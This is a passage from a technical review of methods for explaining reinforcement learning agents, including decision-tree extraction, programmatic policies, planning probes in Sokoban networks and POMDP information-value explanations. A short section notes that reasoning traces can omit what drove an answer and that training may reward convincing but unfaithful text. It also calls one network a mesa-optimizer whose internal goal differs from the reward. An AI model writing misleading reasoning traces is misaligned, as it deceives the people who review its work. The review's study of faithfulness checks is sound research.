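The score also doesn't depend on how often a situation occurs. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, raises this objection to a related measure, the difference in value between the actions that two policies would choose. In his example, an agent crosses a small grid towards a goal worth +1 and sometimes slips sideways. He compares the best possible policy with one that takes the shortest path. The measure is highest at the square next to a pool of lava, where the best policy steps away and the other risks a slip. Lee prefers to measure how much the return from the start would change if the agent switched policies on reaching a given square. This measure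 is highest at a different square because it also depends on how likely the agent is to get there. HIGHLIGHTS reduces the problem by choosing situations from recorded runs, but a situation from one run in a thousand can still take up a large part of the summary.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Most people would rather read a sentence than a chart, and a language model can write one for any policy, but it will sound convincing whether or not it is true. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to limit made-up explanations by first training a decision tree to imitate the policy. For the action in question, they follow the tree from the top to the end of a branch and record the tests along the way, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble. The language model then writes an explanation from these tests,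 a description of the task and some examples.

They tested this in a simulated rescue mission with hand-written policies, so they knew what each agent was really doing. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it. Others explored every room first. The most revealing cases were those in which both strategies would produce the same next move. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90 percent of 20 such cases if it had the tests from the tree. If it had only examples of the agent's behaviour, or no information about the behaviour at all, it was never right. It assumed that the agent was clearing rubble, because that is what a sensible rescuer would do. In other words, it explained the task and not the policy. (The tree didn't solve everything. In the same cases, GPT-4 identified the agent's specific goal only 35 percent of the time.)

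The researchers checked GPT-4's explanations by hand for invented content and found the least in those based on the tree. Giving the model examples of behaviour sometimes led to more invention than giving it nothing, apparently because its explanations were more cautious when it had less information. Ordinary readers are not a substitute for such checks. In the team's user study, the statements that the 29 participants marked as false had no significant relationship to the statements that were actually false.

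An invented motive is harder to detect than an invented detail about the surroundings. If the text mentions rubble in a room that has none, a program can catch the error by comparing the text with the recorded state. That comparison cannot catch a false motive, because the recorded state does not include motives. Zhang and colleagues could recognise one because their policies were written by hand, but for a neural network the engineer has to go back to changing the input and watching the action. She also has to check two possible sources of error, since the tree may have copied the network badly and the language model may have misreported the tree.

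Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose, much as people get by with a rough idea of what a dog or a colleague is thinking. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to guess where the robot will go next. An investigator would do better to read the tree's tests directly, although those also come from a copy of the policy.

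## Policies and networks that people can read

The decision tree in the rescue experiment only described the agent's policy. If engineers use such a tree as the controller, they can measure any harmful difference from the original network as a drop in return. However, a policy simple enough to read may perform worse.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree maps an input to an action through a series of questions, such as "is more than 40 metres of road visible?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action. The questions and actions are the tree's *nodes*, and the actions, which end its branches, are also called *leaves*. Trees are hard to train from rewards because a small change to a question near the top can send many inputs down a different branch.

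Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this difficulty by training a network first and then copying it. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree (or, in the first round, the network) and record the situations it reaches.
2. Look up the action the network would take in each situation, and add these examples to the collection.
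3. Draw a training set from the whole collection, favouring situations in which a mistake would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on that set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. It has to run both the tree and the network because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network never reaches.

The weight of a situation in the third step is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the network's expected return minus the return it expects after the worst possible action. If the network always takes the action with the highest value, this is the same as the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. With the values from the previous section, a moment when a van is probably behind the trucks has a weight of 5.9, and a moment at an empty road has a weight of 0.48. VIPER is therefore about 12 times as likely to draw the first. The weights depend on the network's own estimates,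 so if the network underrates a danger, the tree gets too little practice with it.

Bastani and colleagues use a row of squares to show why the weights matter. A large prize lies below a square near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network goes left and then steps down to the large prize. A policy that always goes left matches the network at every step except one but earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right differs from it at almost every step and earns nearly as much as the network. The share of actions that a copy gets right is therefore a poor measure of its performance.

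VIPER produced these trees:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running body | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Imitation without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong. VIPER scored 20 out of 21 with only 127 nodes, but needed a tree six times as large to get the last point. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size.

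### What a tree makes it possible to prove

In the simplified Pong, a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. The 31-node tree did this perfectly in 50 test games. The tree's rules and the ball's movements follow simple formulas, so the team could also use a solver program to check every starting position at once. The solver found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

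The team could fix this either by adding a rule at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its speed stays within set limits. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network didn't fail from the same starting position, but the team couldn't tell whether it would fail from others.

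A proof like this covers every case that the model allows, including cases nobody thought to test. But it requires an accurate model of the environment, and the team had none for Atari Pong, so there they calculated only the smallest change in the inputs that would change the tree's action. Counterfactual explanations use the same calculation, and for a tree the answer is exact. It took less than three seconds per situation. A leading tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

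The proofs for the cart and pole were weaker. One used simplified physics to show that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. The team also wanted to prove that the controller would bring the pole to rest upright, but neither the network nor its tree would do so, although both had perfect scores. They had to copy a conventional controller calculated from the physics to get a tree with this property.

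### Programs as policies

A program can calculate with its inputs as well as compare them with thresholds. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that could drive a simulated racing car. Their template, called a *sketch*, allowed programs to switch between PID controllers, which are standard engineering devices that respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing. The search tried different program structures and adjusted their numbers to imitate a trained network. As in VIPER, it also ran each new program to find situations the network hadn't met.

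One program for the accelerator uses only 2 of the car's 29 sensors, engine speed and position across the track:

acceleration = 3.97 (c − rₜ) + 0.01 Σ(c − r) + 48.79 (rₜ₋₁ − rₜ)

Here r is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers the last five readings. The target c is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. In other words, the program tries to hold a steady engine speed and eases off if the speed is rising quickly. (Five readings are all the memory it has. A policy that must remember for longer needs another readable form, such as a finite-state controller, whose memory is a finite set of labelled states.)

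Reading the program suggests that the higher target rarely applies, because the position sensor runs from −1 to 1 and the car is probably outside the narrow central strip nearly all the time. On the easier of the two training tracks, a program with no conditions was only 0.04 seconds a lap slower. The search chose the 0.40 target because it worked, but the program doesn't show why it worked.

The programs were slower than the network by 13 percent on the easier track and 45 percent on the harder one. They also depended heavily on the human-designed sketch. Without it, a 12-hour search found no program that could finish a race. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed hardly changes over six readings, the program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49. They also proved limits on the program's commands, but these were wider than the simulator's own limits, so they were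 of little use there. Neither proof shows that the car will stay on the track.

The programs coped much better than the networks with faults and new tracks. When the two sensors the program relies on were blocked half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21. On four new tracks, the programs finished every race and the networks crashed in all of them. This looked like strong evidence that readable policies handle unfamiliar conditions better.

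Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove more slowly. The researchers trained new networks with half as much reward for speed. The table shows what percentage of the networks that had learned the training track also finished the new one.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
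|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| New track 1 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| New track 2 | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Harder training track | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| New track 3 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| New track 4 | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks usually handled the new tracks too, so most of the programs' advantage there probably came from their speed. But the networks were much less reliable to train. Only 13 of 30 learned the easier training track, and only 4 of 15 learned the harder one.

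The same team found a similar explanation for an experiment with a robot on a grid. Programs trained on small grids had handled grids of 100 by 100 squares better than networks had, but the networks had received the whole grid as input, while the programs had received only a few facts, such as whether the square ahead was clear. When networks received similarly limited input and their own previous action, they got perfect scores on four of five tasks on the large grid, while the programs did so on two. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that need structures such as a stack, a list from which the agent always takes the newest item. These results weaken the argument that readable policies drive better, but the ability to inspect and check them is still a reason to use them.

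### A map of the policy

Engineers can keep the network and draw a graph of its behaviour. Topin and Veloso (2019) call theirs an *abstracted policy graph* in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Each node stands for a group of situations that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

To build the graph, a program first sorts recorded situations by the agent's action. Within each group, it looks for the yes-or-no feature with the largest effect on the expected return:

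I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of situations without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are their average values. Suppose the car waits in 100 recorded moments. A pedestrian is on the road in 20 of them, which have an average value of 0.2, and the other 80 have an average value of 0.6. The importance of the pedestrian is then 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.16. If this is above a chosen threshold, the program splits the group in two. It stops splitting when no feature's importance exceeds the threshold, then counts how often the agent moved between the groups.

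Topin and Veloso tested the method on a manufacturing puzzle they had designed. In one version, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, but making item 3 uses up item 4, so the agent has to make item 4 twice. With 15 items there are 32,768 possible states. A graph built from a tenth of the usable states was right more than 93 percent of the time about whether a feature mattered. In puzzles with up to a billion states, the number of nodes grew far more slowly than the number of states. When production was partly random, the graph's predictions of the agent's actions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

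The graph does not reduce performance because the original policy stays in control. The only guarantee is that the program can build the graph in a reasonable time, and the result can be misleading. If waiting for a pedestrian and waiting for a hidden van have the same expected return, they could share a node. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, since its strict rules create many situations that an agent should treat identically.

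### How large a readable tree can be

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 384 comparisons and 385 leaves but is at most 16 levels deep. A person can therefore trace a single action with no more than 16 comparisons, which may be enough for an investigator. But understanding how the tree behaves in general would mean keeping hundreds of rules in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction and concludes that people can't work through such deep trees themselves.

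Training a small tree directly avoids the loss from copying. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that does this. The tree makes ordinary yes-or-no decisions when it acts, but the training algorithm treats each decision as a smooth function so it can calculate which way to adjust the thresholds. The critic is a neural network, but nobody needs to read it because the finished policy doesn't use it.

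The resulting trees have about 50 nodes on average. Marton and colleagues report that the trees match networks in most of the tests. In Lunar Lander, however, the directly trained tree landed poorly, scoring −57 against the network's 241, though it did better than two trees copied from networks, which scored −150 and −197.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, train a large decision tree to copy a network and then prune it. Even with up to 1,024 leaves, their trees lost 44 percent of the network's reward on the half-cheetah and 54 percent on a simulated walker. VIPER's tree lost only 4 percent on the half-cheetah, but the difference is mainly because Ringer and Tokic's network was better. Their tree scored 5,023 and VIPER's scored 4,014, though scores from different experiments may not be fully comparable.

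On simpler tasks, the copies lost little or nothing. A tree for a version of Lunar Lander scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. Scores varied so much between attempts that the rise from 138 to 206 may be due to chance, but the result suggests most of the original tree was unnecessary.

Their main pruning method removes the branches that the agent uses least, then runs the smaller tree and restores the branches if the average reward has fallen too far. This could remove a branch for a rare emergency if the emergency doesn't occur in the test runs. VIPER instead gives extra weight to situations where a mistake would be serious, however rare they are.

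Ringer and Tokic measure readability by counting leaves, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown this to be the right measure for their trees, and their preprint includes no study with readers. Readability also depends on the question at each node. Marton and colleagues point out that the copying method Ringer and Tokic later used allows questions that combine several inputs. A question such as "is 0.3 times the height plus 1.2 times the speed above 0.7?" is harder to understand than "is the speed above 2?" A patient reader could probably manage a tree with 50 simple questions but not one with 5,000. For sizes in between, engineers would have to test whether their own readers can understand their own tree.

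### Whether the inputs are readable

A short policy is useless to readers who can't interpret its inputs. VIPER's tree for Pong took in seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed, which another program had extracted from the screen. A tree that worked on pixels might check whether the pixel in row 40, column 12 is brighter than some value, which would tell a person very little. Verma and colleagues likewise tested only on numerical sensor readings and left images for later work.

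Many machines supply meaningful numbers, such as joint angles, temperatures and pressures. But a car with cameras needs a separate system, usually a neural network, to find vehicles and measure their distances. If that system misses a cyclist, a car controlled by a readable decision tree can still pull out in front of him. A proof that the tree never causes a collision doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the distances are correct. Engineers can still check after an accident whether the detected distances or the tree's rule was wrong.

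### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

If no small tree or program performs well enough, researchers can try to work out what the network itself is doing. They have made unusual progress with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban rewards planning ahead because the player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers had given it no planner and no model of how boxes move. It played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets, and it could see the whole board. Its network had three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square, and updated them three times before each move.

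To test whether these numbers contained a plan, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply each stored number by a weight and add up the results. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto a square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square and had 160 adjustable parameters, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board directly. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

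This shows that the network contains information about its future moves, but not that it uses the information. To test that, the team designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the numbers stored for squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one:

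g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of numbers stored for a square and w is the list of weights for the chosen prediction. They tried this on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and repeated the test with random weights for comparison. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
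|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network, but changes made with the probe weights worked much more often. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the agent followed the new one for the rest of the level.

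Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps before it moved. The probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait, as expected if the network was improving its plan. During training, the agent began to benefit from these pauses at about the time the probes began to work well. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans consisted mostly of examples in which the arrows first followed a blocked route and then switched to a better one.

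### How the network extends its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a second team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looked for the mechanism in a closely related network. This network has 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for each square of the board. The team could read the plan directly from 59 of these channels, without training a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

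The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small sets of weights, which the team calls plan extension kernels, copy each mark to the next square in the same direction. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so the network prefers to continue straight ahead.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels spread these back along the route and erase a dead end.
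4. If two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The third step provides a mechanism for rejecting bad routes, which the examples from Bush and colleagues could only suggest. The team tested the fourth step by cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes then stayed active.

They also erased the information that channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, against 10.5 percent for the other 37. Changing the box channels made the agent take a different next move, chosen by the researchers, 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent using the corresponding probes from earlier work. For the channels that represent the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues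 conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it. A probe can therefore be accurate and still partly misidentify what causes the agent's behavior.

Knowing the mechanism allowed the team to predict the effect of changing it. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards. When the team made the network's plan extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, it could maintain longer routes and solved a 40-by-40 level.

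They also found that what the network had learned differed from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't represent the length of a route. The network usually chooses a short route because that route connects a box to a target first, and the team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. This label depends partly on the team's suggestion that the numbers in the path channels are estimates of value, though they differ from ordinary value estimates in several ways.

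The description is incomplete. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels, and erasing the non-path channels did some harm, so they can't rule out that the network does something else that matters. They worked out the mechanism in one network and found its main parts in four others trained from different starting points.

Sokoban also made the network easier to interpret than most controllers would be. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan about each square. The game has few possible moves, and the whole board is visible. A network that drives a car from camera images has no such grid, and its plan would have to allow for vehicles hidden from its cameras. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would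 learn to plan in any environment.

### Reasoning written in words

Some language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes corrects its own mistakes in its written reasoning. Anyone can read this text without a probe. But the network that produces it is no easier to interpret, and it can use information that it never writes down.

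An engineer can test a trace much as the researchers tested the Sokoban plans. She can reverse an important step in the text and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. She can also change a fact in the question. If the answer changes but the reasoning never mentions the fact, the trace left out something that affected the answer.

Training doesn't ensure that a trace will pass. A model can earn a reward for a correct answer even if its trace is incomplete, and rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach it to write convincing text.

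In a small 2026 tiger experiment by Chattopadhayay and Halder, GPT-4o chose the right door no more often with a belief stated in words than without one, so a written account may have little effect on a model's decisions. But GPT-4o was not trained to reason at length, and the result is little evidence about models that were. A reasoning trace from one of those models is a useful lead for an investigator, who should still test it on the kind of decision in question.

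## Explaining an agent that cannot see the whole situation

An agent with incomplete information sometimes acts only to learn something. At the blocked crossing, the car creeps forward to see past the trucks, and a doctor may order a scan even though it doesn't treat the patient. Such actions make no direct progress towards the goal, so they will seem like mistakes if they are explained only in terms of progress. A better explanation includes what information is missing and what difference it would make.

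### Why listening can look pointless

In the tiger problem, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 after one growl from the left. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1.

| What the agent does next | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Opens the right-hand door now | −6.5 |
| Listens once more, then has to open a door | −7.5 |
| Listens until one side is two growls ahead, then opens the other door | About 5.0 |

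In the second row, opening a door after the next growl still yields −6.5 points on average, and the agent also loses 1 point for listening. The extra growl doesn't help because it never leads to a better choice. After a growl from the left, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway, and after a growl from the right, both doors are equally bad.

In the third row, the agent can respond to a growl from the right by listening again. That puts it back to one growl ahead, at a cost of 1 point. A second growl from the left, which comes 74.5 percent of the time, makes opening the right-hand door worth 6.7. If W is the value of being one growl ahead, then

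W = −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (W − 1)

which gives a W of about 5.0. An explanation that looks one step ahead would therefore call listening a waste of a point, although it is much the best action.

A well-trained agent's action values include the expected rewards from all later steps, so listening would correctly have the highest value. But the values don't show that listening is better because of the information it provides. Splitting them by type of reward would show that listening lowers the expected penalty from the tiger, but not that it does so by helping the agent find out which door to avoid.

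### What the agent would do if it knew

One way to find out how missing information affects an agent is to supply that information and see what changes. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this called *sequential information probing*. The researchers place the agent in a "mirror world", identical to the original except that the agent can see certain facts perfectly, and after some number of steps the agent goes back to the original world. They measure its expected return or its behaviour with and without this period of better information.

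The number of steps for which the agent receives the missing information matters. In one example, a car can take a short route straight across a junction or a longer one that turns right. Its estimates of the traffic improve while it waits and get worse when it moves. With full information, it would drive into the junction, then go straight on if the way was clear and turn right if not. With its real sensors, it always takes the longer route, because it would lose track of the traffic halfway across. Revealing the traffic for one step shortens the wait but doesn't change the route. The car tries the short route only if it can count on this information for several steps, so a method that changes the input for a single step would never reveal this behaviour.

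There are three variants:

- *Guaranteed*: the agent has the information for exactly K steps and plans accordingly.
- *Probabilistic*: after each step, the agent keeps the information with probability λ and otherwise loses it for good. It plans with this in mind.
- *Myopic*: the agent has the information for K steps but keeps its original policy, which it applies to the more accurate belief.

The guaranteed variant takes the most computation to prepare, and the myopic one takes the least.

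The first measurement is the *value of information*, the gain in expected return if the agent can see a set of facts F for the next K steps:

VoI(b, F, K) = E_{s∼b} [ V_{F,s}(b, K) − V(b) ]

Here b is the agent's current belief and V(b) is its expected return without help. V_{F,s}(b, K) is its expected return if the true state is s and it can see the facts in F. Nobody knows the true state, so the formula averages over the states the agent considers possible, weighted by its belief. If several facts are missing, Shapley values divide the total among them.

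In a single round of the tiger problem, an agent that knew where the tiger was would gain 10 points. An agent that doesn't know, and listens until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other, expects 4 points at the start, 5 after one growl and 6.7 after two in a row from the same door. The value of information about the tiger's location is therefore about 6 points at the start, 5 after one growl and 3.3 after two.

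The value is still 3.3 when the agent stops listening and opens a door. Another growl would be imperfect evidence, and waiting for it would delay the next round. A high value therefore identifies something the agent would benefit from knowing, but it doesn't prove that the agent is currently trying to find it out. Mahmud and colleagues more cautiously describe the value as an indicator of how likely the agent is to seek information.

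Their second measurement, the *influence of information*, is about the behaviour itself. It compares how likely the agent was to take the recorded actions with how likely it would have been if it had known the facts:

IoI = E [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | bₜ) − log π_F(aₜ | bₜ,F) ]

Here π is the original policy, π_F is the policy of the informed agent, and bₜ,F is the belief at step t with the facts filled in. The average is over the possible true states. A positive result means the agent would have been less likely to act this way if it had known the facts.

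A policy that always picks the same action for a given belief gives every other action a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The method therefore assigns the other actions a small total probability. Suppose this is 10 percent in the tiger problem, split equally between the other two actions. At the start, the ordinary agent listens with a probability of 0.9 and the informed agent with a probability of 0.05. The influence of information on listening is therefore log₂(0.9/0.05), or about 4.2 bits, because the ordinary agent listens to gain information. After two growls from the left, the ordinary agent opens the right-hand door for the reward. The informed agent would do the same in 97 percent of cases, so the influence is only about 0.1 bits.

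If the agent is a planner that chooses actions from an explicit belief, this method changes the belief and recalculates what the agent would do. This directly tests how the belief affects the action, but not whether the belief is right. Suppose the car at the crossing puts the chance of a hidden vehicle at 2 percent when it should be 60 percent. If not going is worth 0, the car calculates that knowing whether a vehicle is there would be worth only 0.2 points, but by going without knowing, it loses an average of 6 points compared with an informed choice. The car assigns no value to learning a fact that the designers left out of its model.

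### Tests in simulated and real traffic

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on four small models of driving. They prepared the explanations 30 times for each model and measured how much the results varied. They did this first with a standard approximate planner and then with deep reinforcement learning, which they intend for problems too large for the planner. The consistency score is the negative logarithm of the average squared difference from the mean, so a higher score means the results varied less. The table gives the scores for the guaranteed variant.

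| Model | States | Value: planner | Value: deep learning | Influence: planner | Influence: deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected left turn | 12 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 14.0 | 2.6 |
| Crossroads | 12 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Traffic light | 24 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Pedestrian | 36 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

Deep learning was less consistent in every case. The scale is logarithmic, so the drop from 8.2 to 1.1 in the pedestrian model means the variation was more than a thousand times larger, if the logarithm is natural. An engineer who trained the explanation network twice could get noticeably different values. The team suggests using several networks together, which should reduce the variation but would take more computation.

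The deep-learning version's explanations may also be unfaithful to the original agent, because a second network estimates what the informed agent would do. The team trained this network to behave like the original when it receives no extra information. In the guaranteed variant, it matched the original policy's actions about 91 to 97 percent of the time. Where their actions differ, the explanation describes a slightly different agent.

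The variants can also disagree about which facts are most valuable. On the pedestrian model, the rankings from the guaranteed and myopic variants had a correlation of only 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings. Both rankings are valid, because the guaranteed variant is for an agent that can plan around the information and the myopic variant is for one that can't. The value of information at the start of a drive predicted which facts would influence the car's behaviour, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.88 for the guaranteed variant. But this is weak support for the method, because the two measurements come from the same calculations and the team proves that they are mathematically related.

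The team, which included researchers at Nissan, also installed the method in a self-driving test car. The car's decision module combines about 20 POMDPs, each for one kind of encounter, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. A screen for developers shows a question mark over each object whose state would be useful for the car to know, and the mark is more solid when the value of information is higher. The system produces ten explanations a second for each POMDP.

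On one test drive with a safety driver, the car stopped at a red light and the screen showed no question mark. When the light turned green, a question mark appeared over it, and the car stayed still because its estimate of the light's colour had not yet settled. Fainter marks appeared over an oncoming vehicle, which would matter once the car moved. A saliency map might also have highlighted the traffic light, but it wouldn't have shown whether the car was stopped because the light was red or because its estimate of the colour was uncertain.

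This is a good illustration of what the method can do on a working vehicle, but it is only one example. The paper reports neither a user study nor how many faults developers found using the question marks.

### Comparing the agent's route with the user's

People often ask why an agent didn't do something else, and hindsight can make the alternative look better than it was. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot on a grid that doesn't know where the missing person is. The robot gets a noisy reading when within one square of the person and finds them by entering the same square. Finding the person is worth 500 points, and visiting a particular place of interest is worth 3.

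The robot finds the person in a far corner. The user now knows where the person was, and asks why the robot didn't visit the place of interest and then go straight to that corner. That route would have scored 334 points in this case, against 270 for the robot's own. To explain the robot's choice, the researchers compare the two routes over every place where the person could have been:

| Route | Place of interest | Person found | Expected points |
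|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 366 |
| User's route | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150 |

The middle columns are *feature expectations*, the average number of times each event happens, with later events discounted. Multiplying each by its reward and adding the results gives the expected points. The robot's policy finds the person more than twice as often, and finding the person matters far more than finding the place of interest.

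This contrastive explanation separates how often something happens from how much it is worth, which a single score would combine. A user who disagrees can therefore say whether she doubts the forecast or wants different priorities. In a second example, the user asks why the robot skipped a more valuable place, and the comparison shows that the robot could not reach it by either route on its remaining battery.

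But the comparison favours the robot, because the program treats the user's route as a fixed list of moves, while the robot's policy responds to what it observes. A person following her own route would change course if a reading indicated that someone was nearby. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Part of the gap between 0.731 and 0.296 may come from the robot's ability to react, but the table doesn't show how much.

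The comparison also covers whole routes, so it doesn't identify which moves were for gathering information. The robot might cross the middle of the grid because it can check more squares from there, but the table has no column for what the robot learned. The planner does use the belief to compute the policy. The team wrote the plain-language explanations by hand for two examples and didn't test them on users.

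### Turning a network's memory into a finite-state machine

The methods so far work best for agents with an explicit belief. A recurrent network's memory is only a list of unlabelled numbers. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) tried to replace these numbers with a small set of memory states. The result is a finite-state controller, which can be drawn as a diagram where each state has an action and the current state and new observation determine the next state.

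They proceed as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its processed observations at every step.
2. Train two small networks to compress these records into codes made up only of −1, 0 and 1, and then to reconstruct the originals.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the codes. If performance falls, train the combined network to imitate the original.
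4. Run it again and list every code that occurs and every move from one code to another.
5. Merge states that are equivalent, meaning that they always lead to the same actions.

The researchers first tried this on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. One task needed only the current observation, one needed only a memory of how much time had passed, and one needed both. The method recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 tests.

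They then applied it to six Atari games. For Pong, it reduced 373 states to 3, one for each action. The next state depended only on the latest observation, so the policy's memory was unnecessary. In Bowling, the policy ignored the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of actions. Its designers could easily have missed this if they had only watched it play.

The extracted machine can play the game itself, so the researchers can test it by its score. It matched the original network in Pong, Freeway and Bowling, and matched or nearly matched it in Boxing. In Breakout the score fell from 773 to 423 at best, and in Space Invaders from 1,820 to 1,430, partly because the codes lost information about rare moments. After clearing the first wall in Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machine never pressed it. If an operator were using the original network, a diagram of that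 machine would describe a different policy.

A small machine can also be hard to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging equivalent states combined moments in Pong that look completely different to a person. They therefore start with the full machine and simplify only the drawing, for example by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. This leaves the *decision points*, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

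Their Pong machine had one decision point, which it reached once per rally. The researchers compared two almost identical screens that led to different branches and calculated which pixels made the difference. The ball and the tips of the paddles stood out. The ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. Without knowing this, the pixels could suggest to a reader that the agent was planning its shot.

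To check whether the agent needed this distinction, the researchers removed one branch so that the machine always took the other. The machine still won every point. They did the same throughout the machines for seven Atari games, keeping each cut if the score didn't fall too far. In Space Invaders, one machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. In all seven games, the cuts left a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on what was on the screen.

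The original agents used the screen, in that a different image could lead to a different action, but they didn't need to. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good roads according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature determines the route, but someone who heard only that would misunderstand why the driver arrives on time. To understand a memory, an engineer therefore has to find out both whether it affects the action and whether the agent would do worse without it.

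These games had no randomness, so a fixed sequence of actions could succeed. The agents needed their observations in games where chance mattered. After pruning, one machine for Lunar Lander still had 184 of its 195 decision points, too many to describe concisely. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs passed through largely separate sets of states, and the method didn't produce a readable machine. The researchers aren't sure whether this is a weakness of the method or a sign that the network had memorised many separate routines.

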